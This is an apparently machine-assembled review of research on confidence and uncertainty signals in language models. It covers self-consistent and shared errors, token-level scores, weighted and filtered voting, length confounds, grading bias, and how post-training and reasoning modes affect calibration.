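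A learned misconception is a false association the model acquired in training, such as a link between the Royal Society and 1662. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports errors that fit this description. All three additional samples supported four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by a Claude Sonnet model. These six errors included wrong claims about a boxer and the origin of the ambulance. The cases are few, and the study did not trace them to training data. Tan and colleagues also suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training as causes, but they tested neither.

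A shortcut is a habitual method that the model applies where it does not fit, such as dividing by the wrong year's revenue whenever a question asks for growth. Some of Wang's results are compatible with shortcuts. In 38% to 53% of the unanimous errors on FinQA, the reasoning contained every number that the correct solution needs but reached a wrong result. Either a wrong formula or a repeated arithmetic error would produce this pattern, and Wang's automatic classification does not distinguish between them.

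The evidence for misreading is also indirect. In another 27% to 38% of Wang's unanimous errors, the reasoning omitted at least one number that the correct solution uses. A model that reads the wrong line or year of a table would make this kind of error. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova saw a possible case of misreading when they reversed the meaning of a question, which should change the answer. They suggest a model that keeps its wrong answer may have missed the reversal, but they cannot confirm this from their data.

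To test these explanations, researchers would have to change one suspected cause at a time, as Ding did with the order of the options. For example, they could add a false statement to the training data and count how often the model repeats it.

### Errors that models share

If each model had its own biases, comparing different models' answers would expose the errors that resampling one model misses. This works less well the more often the models make the same mistake.

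In one comparison, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But Llama was five times as large and may have known more of the answers. The questions were also open-ended, which allows many different wrong answers, whereas a four-option question allows only three.

Overlap appears to be higher on multiple-choice questions. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each Claude model on the GPQA questions that both answered wrongly. The expected share in the table accounts for how often each model chose each letter when it was wrong.

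| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models answered the same six of the 46 questions wrongly. All four models chose the same option on at least one of those six, which may mean that its answer key is wrong.

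Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found 159 cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, about 3.5 times the 45 expected if the models' errors were independent. Hard questions cause more errors in every model, which produces an overlap even when the models fail for different reasons, so the excess does not necessarily imply a shared misconception.

A larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same answer, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Some pairs were closely related, such as two Llama models that gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Replacing a weak second model with a better one may therefore add knowledge but also make the two models' mistakes more similar.

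Voting across models has the same limit as voting across samples. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though weak models in the group could also have lowered the vote's accuracy. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if each question has four options, 15 models guessing at random would achieve about the same.

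### Looking beyond the answers

When all the samples agree, a detector needs another source of information. Researchers have tried the raw logits, the model's internal states and a second model. The studies in the table used different questions and baselines, so their AUROC values are not comparable across rows.

| Source of information | Baseline AUROC | AUROC with the method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
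| Raw logits (Ma and colleagues) | 0.50, semantic entropy | 0.59 to 0.67 | Several samples and access to logits |
| Internal states (Wang) | 0.55 to 0.62, best single output signal | 0.70 to 0.77 | Open weights and labelled answers for each task |
| A second model's internal states (Tan and colleagues) | 0.75 to 0.86, the first model's internal states | 0.81 to 0.93 | Access to the internal states of both models and labelled answers |

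Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use the height of the logits, which softmax discards because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Their method groups answers by meaning and gives a group $C$ the uncertainty score

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} x_{i,t}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $x_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token $t$. Higher logits give a lower score and so indicate more confidence. The reasoning behind this is that logits tend to be higher on material that the model has learned well.

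Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on Chinese and English factual questions. When every sampled answer to a question has the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones and its AUROC is 0.50. On these questions, Semantic Energy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, a modest improvement. The test did not compare Semantic Energy with ordinary token probabilities, so the results do not show that the absolute level of the logits produced the improvement. The usual training objective depends only on probabilities, so it does not fix what a given level means.

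Wang's method averages the model's hidden states over the answer's tokens and uses a linear classifier to predict whether the answer is correct. Among unanimous FinQA answers, it distinguished wrong answers from correct ones better than token probabilities or P(True) did for all three models. If a company could check 20% of all answers, selecting them with the classifier would catch 40% of Qwen's unanimous errors, compared with 23% for P(True). For Llama, the figures are 26% and 7%.

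The classifier's AUROC should be compared with about 0.63 rather than 0.5, because a classifier trained on the hidden states of a network with random weights reached 0.63 from surface features of the text. The classifier's advantage over the output signals also did not transfer between tasks. When it was trained on one of two sets of financial questions, FinQA and TAT-QA, and tested on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 and it usually did worse than the output signals. Much of the advantage was present before the model began its answer, which suggests that the classifier partly detects questions the model tends to get wrong.

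Tan and colleagues give the first model's answer to a second model and train a classifier on the second model's hidden states. They then combine this classifier's score with the score from a classifier on the first model. The second model only has to read the answer, so the method needs no extra samples. In-domain AUROC on self-consistent errors rose by 0.01 to 0.08 across four models and two question sets.

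Larger second models helped most. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to the science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with Llama 3.2 3B and to 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination gave no weight to the first model's own states. Part of the gain may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge, in which case a user might do better to ask the larger model directly.

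*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only generated text. It compares how similar a model's answers are to one another with how similar they are to answers from other models of about the same size. If one model always answers 1662 and the others answer 1660, its own samples show no uncertainty, but the gap between models is large. In tests with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers, adding this gap to the usual disagreement score improved the ranking of answers and flagged confident errors. The method cannot flag an error that all the models share.

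Detecting an error also does not correct it. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) describes a checking method that separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly in a small test (AUROC 0.99) but changed no task outcomes, despite using more than four times as many model calls. The gain from replacing answers is the share of tasks where a right answer replaces a wrong one, minus the share where a wrong answer replaces a right one. When an error is self-consistent, a new sample from the same model will almost always repeat it, so the replacement has to come from another source, such as a document, a calculator or a person.

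## Do the proxies find right answers or only easy questions?

Bahuguna's answer-token margins gave some indication of which questions to check, but not of which answer to believe. Other confidence scores can fail in the same way, because deciding what to check requires comparing scores across questions, while choosing an answer requires comparing scores for different answers to the same question.

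### A high AUROC that cannot choose an answer

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions and ten responses to each.

| | Right responses | Wrong responses | Score of every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard question | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The pooled responses include ten right and ten wrong ones, which form 100 right-wrong pairs. In 81 pairs, the right response answers the easy question and the wrong one answers the hard question, so the right response scores higher. Another 18 pairs are ties because both responses answer the same question, and in the remaining pair the wrong response scores higher. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. Within each question, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score cannot help choose an answer.

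Good calibration also doesn't show that a confidence score distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, describe a model that gets some questions right 95% of the time and others 5% of the time. Scoring every answer to the easier questions 0.95 and every answer to the harder ones 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no basis for preferring one answer to a question over another.

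Within a question, agreement always ranks the most common answer first. So when only two answers occur, its within-question AUROC is 1 if the majority answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### Four token scores on five models

Zhou and colleagues made both kinds of comparison on the same responses. They tested five open reasoning models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The Qwen3 models had 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote 512 responses per question, for a total of about 660,000 across the five models.

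The researchers averaged four token scores over each response: entropy, the log of the maximum probability, self-certainty, and the gap between the logits of the first- and twentieth-ranked tokens. They computed entropy and self-certainty from the 20 most probable tokens and reversed the sign of entropy, so that a higher score always means more certainty.

For comparisons across questions they used the concordance index, or C-index. It takes all pairs of questions that differ in their share of right responses, and asks how often the question with the higher share also has the higher average score. If there are $N$ such pairs, of which $N_{+}$ are in the right order and $N_{=}$ have equal average scores, then

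$$C = \frac{N_{+} + N_{=}/2}{N}$$

Suppose a model gets three questions right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and its average scores for them are 14, 15 and 11. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, so the C-index is 0.67. As with the AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The table gives the within-question AUROC and the across-question C-index for two of the scores, averaged over the three question sets.

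| Model | Logit gap: within | Logit gap: across | Entropy: within | Entropy: across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.502 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.666 | 0.774 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.482 | 0.623 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.510 | 0.632 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.532 | 0.664 |

Self-certainty (0.615 and 0.733) scored almost the same as the logit gap, and maximum probability (0.528 and 0.659) almost the same as entropy. For four of the five models, entropy was no better or barely better than chance at choosing between responses to the same question.

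The gap probably does better partly because it can still vary by several nats at the many positions where the model is nearly certain and entropy is close to zero. The experiment did not test the usual margin over the second token. In a separate set of responses, Zhou and colleagues varied the comparison token from the third to the hundredth, and the average within-question AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.626.

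The C-index exceeded the AUROC in all 60 combinations of model, question set and score, but the two are not directly comparable because the C-index compares averages over hundreds of responses, which removes most of the random variation. To check whether this explains the difference, Zhou and colleagues also compared single responses. A right response had a larger logit gap than a wrong response to a different question in 80% of pairs, but a larger gap than a wrong response to the same question in only 58%. Averaging is therefore not the main explanation. The pooled AUROC was 0.799 because 99% of the right–wrong pairs came from different questions, so that figure alone does not show how weak the score was within a question.

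Part of the difference comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which count towards the C-index but cannot enter a within-question comparison. When Zhou and colleagues left them out, the C-index for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over the AUROC was no longer statistically clear (95% interval −0.007 to 0.112). The lead remained for entropy, at 0.608 against 0.532. A user deciding which questions to check does not know in advance which ones the model always gets right, so the higher figures, which include those questions, describe that use better.

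### Digits and word endings

Some of the variation in these scores is unrelated to correctness. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tokens by the characters they contain and averaged each group's scores over all models and question sets.

| Token type | Logit gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 14.6 | 0.54 |
| Formatting and punctuation | 18.5 | 0.24 |
| Mathematical symbols | 19.6 | 0.16 |
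| Digits | 23.1 | 0.05 |

A response full of arithmetic tends to look more certain than one that argues in words, even if the arithmetic is wrong. The same would apply to single claims, so a claim that consists mostly of numbers will usually have a lower average entropy than one about a cause or a definition.

Entropy also depends on a token's position within a word. In words that the model splits into two tokens, the average entropy was 0.45 nats at the first token and 0.05 at the second. The first token largely determines which word the model is writing, and the second completes the spelling.

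Removing such tokens from the average did not help much. Leaving out the later parts of words and numbers raised the within-question AUROC by at most 0.003 on average, and it lowered the AUROC on GPQA for all four scores. Leaving out digits and a small group of unclassified tokens added 0.005 to 0.008. Averaging each token type separately and giving the four types equal weight worked better, and improved both kinds of comparison for most models. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the C-index of the logit gap from 0.767 to 0.807 and the within-question AUROC from 0.674 to 0.684.

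### Early and late tokens

The two kinds of information also appear at different points in a response. The responses averaged about 10,000 tokens, and Zhou and colleagues computed the logit gap for only the first or last 1,000.

| Tokens scored | Across questions (C-index) | Within a question (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Whole response | 0.740 | 0.615 |

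A score computed from the first 1,000 tokens ranks questions by difficulty almost as well as one computed from the whole response, but it does not separate right responses from wrong ones at all. This is plausible because, early on, responses to the same question share its difficulty and most have not yet taken different routes. By the end, each response depends on its own intermediate results, and doubt about those results can affect the score. The score from the last 1,000 tokens therefore carries information about correctness as well as difficulty.

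Tokens before the final answer also carry the late signal. Removing the answer from the last 1,000 tokens left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.628. The answer tokens alone gave 0.633, the highest average of any segment that Zhou and colleagues compared, though still modest. They note that the content of a response also changes towards its end, so the results do not isolate the effect of position. The pattern did not hold for Gemma 4 26B, where the last 1,000 tokens gave a lower within-question AUROC than the whole response (0.533 compared with 0.568).

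### Weighted votes

A weak within-question signal can still improve a majority vote if each vote is weighted by the response's score. But a good ranking does not guarantee a better result. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five responses give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a score of 2. The score ranks the right response above all the wrong ones, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2.

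Taubenfeld and colleagues had tested weighted voting a year and a half earlier. Nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, generated 30 responses to each question in four sets of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. Their method, confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), gives each response $i$ a vote proportional to $e^{c_i/T}$, where $c_i$ is the response's confidence and a small $T$ enlarges the differences between the votes. The researchers chose $T$ using a tenth of the data.

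They also introduced within-question discrimination, the share of pairs of right and wrong responses to the same question in which the right response has the higher confidence. The last column of the table shows how many fewer responses CISC needed than an equally accurate ordinary vote when CISC used ten.

| Confidence score | ECE after rescaling | Within-question discrimination | Responses saved |
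|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, as 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average token probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting. The four scores ranked in the same order by within-question discrimination as by the number of responses they saved, although four scores are few to support a general rule. With P(True), ten responses did as well as 18.6 in an ordinary vote. The gain in accuracy for the same number of responses was small, about 1.1% in relative terms.

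These results also help explain why weighting by token probability made no difference in the original self-consistency experiments, where the weights were nearly equal. Enlarging the differences between weights raised the saving from 24% to 31% for average token probability and from 32% to 46% for P(True).

Zhou and colleagues combined the early and late signals in a method they call Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS):

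1. Sample complete responses to a question until 32 of them have an average logit gap above a threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until there are 256 responses. The threshold is set separately for each model on another mathematics competition.
2. Rank the responses by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens.
3. Take a vote in which each response's weight is its rank, so that the most certain of 40 responses counts 40 times as much as the least certain.

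Difficult questions tend to have low early scores, so the program samples more responses for them. Zhou and colleagues simulated the method on stored responses.

| Method | Accuracy | Relative token cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 256 responses | 78.71% | 100% |
| Majority vote, 32 responses | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Early rule, majority vote | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Early rule, late weighting (TACS) | 79.54% | 17.6% |
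| Late weighting, 256 responses | 79.71% | 100% |

The 82.4% token saving is less impressive next to the second row, where an ordinary vote over 32 responses uses even fewer tokens than TACS and loses only 0.44 percentage points of accuracy compared with a vote over 256. The early rule adds 0.17 points to the 32-response vote but uses about 40% more tokens. The late weighting adds 1.10 points, which is most of the gain in accuracy. The comparison does not include a weighted vote over a fixed 32 responses, which would show whether the early rule is worth the extra tokens. The gain also depends on the model. TACS beat the full majority vote by 0.9 to 2.1 points for the two Qwen models and the smaller Gemma model, but fell 0.5 points short for Gemma 4 26B and matched it for GPT-OSS-20B.

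### Filtering out uncertain chains

A program can discard the least certain chains instead of weighting the votes. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this method DeepConf in *Deep Think with Confidence*, a paper from Meta AI and the University of California San Diego. Their token score is self-certainty computed over only the most probable tokens. Averaging over a whole chain can dilute the score, so they also score the last 2,048 tokens alone, or the least certain windows of up to 2,048 tokens.

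The main experiment used 512 chains per question and took a weighted vote among the most certain 10%. The table shows some of the results. Each chain's score comes from its last 2,048 tokens in the filtered vote and from the whole chain in the unfiltered vote. HMMT and BRUMO are university-run mathematics competitions, and DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3 model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and competition | Majority vote | Weighted vote, all chains | Weighted vote, top 10% |
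|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting alone changed almost nothing, so the gains come from discarding chains. Filtering can also remove the right answer, as the two losses show. Fu and colleagues attribute such cases to models that are confident on problems they get wrong. Keeping 90% of the chains was safer but rarely improved the vote by much.

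Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the rise from 82.3% to 87.4% is about one and a half problems. Fu and colleagues repeated each test 64 times with different chains, which makes the averages stable for these problems but does not show how well the method would do on others.

DeepConf can also stop a chain early, as soon as the confidence of a window falls below a threshold set from 16 complete chains. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this used 84.7% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 complete chains, and accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the vote.

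Effects were smaller in tests with fewer chains. When Zhou and colleagues applied DeepConf to 256 chains per question, keeping the top 10% ranked by their last tokens gave 79.29% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for the majority vote. Ranking the chains by their least certain windows instead lowered accuracy to 77.51%. With 128 chains, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that scores of this kind barely changed the majority vote unless the program kept only 10% of the chains. That leaves about 13 votes, compared with 51 in the original experiment, so the paper does not present its weaker results as a refutation of that experiment.

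### Scoring reasoning out of order

If token scores reflect the quality of the reasoning, breaking the links between steps should make them less useful. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a January preprint, tested this with three open models. Each model wrote ten responses per question, and a program chose the one with the highest score. Kim and Kim then recomputed the scores under conditions that remove or weaken the connection between steps. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen responses, averaged over five question sets and three scores (self-certainty, entropy and average log-probability). The averages for shuffled steps are calculated from the published results for each set.

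| How the program scores the response | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 51.8% | 32.0% | 32.3% |
| Each step without the earlier steps | 50.0% | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| Each step without the earlier steps or the question | 49.4% | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| With a model of 0.5 billion parameters | 46.7% | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| With the steps in random order | 50.1% | 30.1% | 34.6% |

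Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly measure how fluent or familiar each sentence is, not whether one step follows from another. They propose a score that isolates the dependence between steps and report that choosing responses by this score yields better ones.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because removing the links can lower accuracy only if the normal scores were already good at picking out right responses. For Phi on GPQA, picking by the normal scores gave a right response only 21.7% of the time, while picking at random would have given one 23.9% of the time. A small drop from that level is therefore weak evidence about what the scores measure.

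The preprint's text also doesn't match its tables. According to the text, the average loss was below one percentage point, and Qwen lost 3.9 points on GPQA with the small scoring model. In the tables, Qwen's accuracy there fell from 52.0% to 32.8%, a loss of 19.2 points. The tables also show Qwen3-8B scoring only 36% on GSM8K, whereas Zhao's results imply about 89.5% for an older Qwen model of similar size. The low score may come from a grading error.

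Human judgements support the opposite conclusion. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked two doctoral students, who did not know the model's confidence or the right answer, to look for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses. The students found such signs in 67% of the responses with low confidence compared with other responses to the same question, and in 33% of those with high confidence. The confidence score was the model's judgement of its own finished response, which may depend more on the logic than an average over tokens does. Two of the more common signs, a missing calculation and a final answer that was not among the options, can be spotted without following the argument step by step.

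### Chain length as a rival explanation

Wrong chains tend to be longer than right ones, so a token score could appear to detect errors when it only reflects length. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four question sets, although the two distributions overlapped heavily. Part of this gap arises because hard problems need more work, but wrong chains also tend to be longer than right ones for the same question. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output each answered 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems with both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. Length also predicted correctness in Althoubi's data, though less accurately on question sets other than the one used for fitting.

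In the October preprint *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) directly compared chain length with DeepConf's score for the least certain window. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters generated 16 chains for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 problems from GSM8K. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting a chain's score from the logarithm of its length, relative to other chains for the same problem, and kept only the part of the score that the line did not explain.

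| Within-question AUROC | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain ranked first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Least certain window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Least certain window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking the chains by length alone did better than the confidence score on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. After controlling for length, the confidence score was at chance on both datasets, and the average confidence of the whole chain also fell to chance.

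Much of the link between the least certain window and length arises because a longer chain contains more windows, so its lowest value tends to be lower even if the reasoning is no worse. This effect is larger because confidence stays high or low for long stretches. If each token's confidence were independent of the others, averaging over 2,048 tokens would cancel most of the random variation, and the effect would be small. When Mallappa extended the scored part of the same MATH500 chains from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window fell by 0.74. With the tokens shuffled, it fell by only about 0.15.

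The audit is small, with only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems that had both right and wrong answers, and many chains were shorter than a single window. Filtering also could hardly have improved the vote on MATH500, because the majority was right on 92.0% of problems and at least one of the 16 chains was right on 92.5%. Mallappa notes that DeepConf's gains came from larger models and harder problems, where the relation with length may differ.

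Adjusting confidence for length may also remove real information about correctness. A contradiction may both lower a model's confidence and lengthen the chain as the model rechecks its work. Mallappa found that confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait", and that wrong MATH500 chains contained 6.7 such words per thousand tokens, compared with 5.8 in right ones. The result for the adjusted score therefore shows that confidence added no information beyond length in this data, not that confidence is unrelated to errors. Users still have reason to count tokens instead, since that is simpler and does not require access to probabilities.

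Another way to control for length is to compare only chains of similar length, but *U-Space* points out that this doesn't show what caused the remaining differences. It also tested the effect of length more directly, by lengthening chains without adding information that should change the model's certainty. Some uncertainty scores rose and others fell, depending on how they combine the tokens.

The logit-gap results of Zhou and colleagues are less exposed to the arithmetic effect, because they use averages instead of minimums and because a window of 500 or 1,000 tokens is the same size for nearly every response. But they never compare the logit gap with response length. Length alone achieved a higher AUROC in Mallappa's test than their within-question 0.615, though on different models and problems, so choosing shorter responses might work as well.

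### Length bias in the grading

Length can also distort the AUROC through the labels. Researchers often grade free-text answers automatically, and the grading mistakes may depend on the answer's length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that when the same bias affects both the confidence score and the grading, the AUROC is systematically wrong and can favour one method over another. A larger sample does not fix this, because the error is not random.

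Suppose a model writes 100 short and 100 long answers, and half of each group are right. A confidence score that gives every short answer 1 and every long answer 0 has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks 70 of the short answers and 30 of the long ones as right, the same score has a measured AUROC of 0.70, although it contains no information about which answers are right.

The product of token probabilities falls with length, so a grader that is too strict with long answers would make it look more reliable than it is. Length is the clearest source of bias, but the study suggests that a language model used as a grader might also respond to vocabulary or style associated with high stated confidence. Biased grading matters most for biographies and other free-text answers. It is unlikely to explain the results of Zhou and colleagues or Mallappa, who used questions whose answers are numbers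 or option letters, which a program can check against a key.

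## How do training and longer reasoning change what the proxies show?

Post-training can change how well a model's token probabilities match its accuracy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterward.

One reason may be that the initial training rewards imitation, while post-training can reward correct answers, a contrast that Wagner and Abend draw with their biased coin. Suppose that a model's preferred answer to a certain kind of question is right 70% of the time, and that the model gives this answer a probability of $q$ and its only rival $1-q$. A model that learns to predict texts containing the right answers has an average loss of

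$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. Reinforcement learning from checked answers instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest at $q = 1$.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of further training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data from seven tasks. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, gave an average AUROC of 0.879 and an ECE of 0.034. The AUROC was 0.809 after GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and 0.785 after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that supervised training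 can restore calibration but doesn't measure how much the original training had damaged it.

*On Calibration of Modern Language Models* (ICML 2026) finds that in mathematical reasoning, the probabilities of single tokens can be highly saturated and poorly calibrated, while patterns across the whole chain of reasoning give a more reliable signal. Fitting a correction on labelled examples can recover useful information from a badly calibrated score, and the number of examples needed depends on how hard the questions are.

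### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in training data and size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem in a September 2026 preprint by using Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning mode on or off from the same weights. The study tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models. Counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model, eight models each answered 1,171 problems eight times, producing 74,944 samples.

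Qwen3 still did some reasoning with the mode off. It wrote an average of 1,405 tokens per problem, versus 6,324 with the mode on, so this is closer to a comparison of short and long reasoning.

Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

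Suppose six of eight samples give a wrong number of years between the Royal Society's founding and Newton's election: four answer 41, one answers 42 and one answers 44. The index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.40. It would be 1 if all six answered 41, and 0 if all six differed. The table gives the index's averages over problems with at least two wrong samples. AMC is an American high-school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions from many subjects.

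| Question set | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AIME | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. This consistency is the main evidence, since only six of the differences are statistically clear on their own and all ten come from just two sets of weights.

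The two modes also get different problems wrong. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 25 problems with at least two wrong samples when reasoning was on and 117 when it was off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong samples in both modes. The index rose in nine of the ten comparisons, by a median of 0.124, and the tenth had too few such problems.

Althoubi also reports that reasoning roughly halved the number of different answers on the open-ended sets, for example from 522 to 339 on MATH-500 with the 8B model. This is weaker evidence because a model that makes fewer errors will produce fewer different answers even if its errors are just as varied.

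A preference for certain option positions could explain the rise on multiple-choice questions if it is stronger in one mode than in the other. Althoubi argues that it cannot, because the weights and options stay the same, but did not test this by changing the order of the options.

Longer reasoning does not always make a model's answers more consistent. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues (2025) in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

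### Fewer errors, but more alike

Voting helps less when wrong samples agree, but reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which the model is mostly wrong. On average, fewer than half of the samples were right on 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. Althoubi treats these as the problems where the variety of answers can decide the vote. But they include problems with no right sample, which voting can't get right, so the true share is smaller in both modes.

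When at least one sample but fewer than half were right, the most common answer was right 9.8% of the time for the four reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others. This difference is consistent with concentrated errors making voting less effective, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

Althoubi withdrew two claims because they depended on how accurate the models already were:

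- **A threefold difference in the benefit of voting.** On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models started at about 95% to 96%, so they had less room to improve. Voting closed about a quarter of the gap to 100% in both groups.
- **The rate of unanimously wrong answers.** Althoubi no longer uses this rate as a measure of how concentrated the errors are.

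Bahuguna's study left open why agreement failed, and Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors were the cause. This is plausible, but the Qwen3 comparison does not test it directly because Bahuguna's two models had no reasoning mode to switch on or off.

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five question sets. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

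This result is evidence against large gains, but it does not rule out small ones. The average improvement was 0.15 percentage points on MATH-500 and 0.61 on AIME. Taubenfeld and colleagues reported small gains using 30 responses per question and deliberately exaggerated weights, whereas Althoubi used eight samples. The 280 combinations also exclude methods that discard uncertain chains, such as DeepConf.

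### Token scores and sampled answers

Althoubi also fitted a linear model that predicts correctness on MATH-500 from six signals, including agreement, length and the log-probability of the answer. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on answer log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. Althoubi concludes that a more probable answer predicts correctness when reasoning is off and error when it is on. At 32B, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on.

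A negative weight means that, among answers with the same agreement, length and other signals, those with a higher log-probability were less likely to be right. It does not show that a higher log-probability would predict errors if used alone. The weights also come from a single fit without error margins. Still, they are a reason to retest a scoring rule before using it in another mode.

Answer-token entropy was also unstable. Its AUROC, averaged over the five question sets, ranged from 0.45 to 0.62 across the eight models. For the larger Olmo model, it was 0.39 on MATH-500 and 0.80 on AIME. Entropy over the eight sampled answers did much better, averaging between 0.83 and 0.88. This gap fits the saturation Bahuguna found at the answer token.

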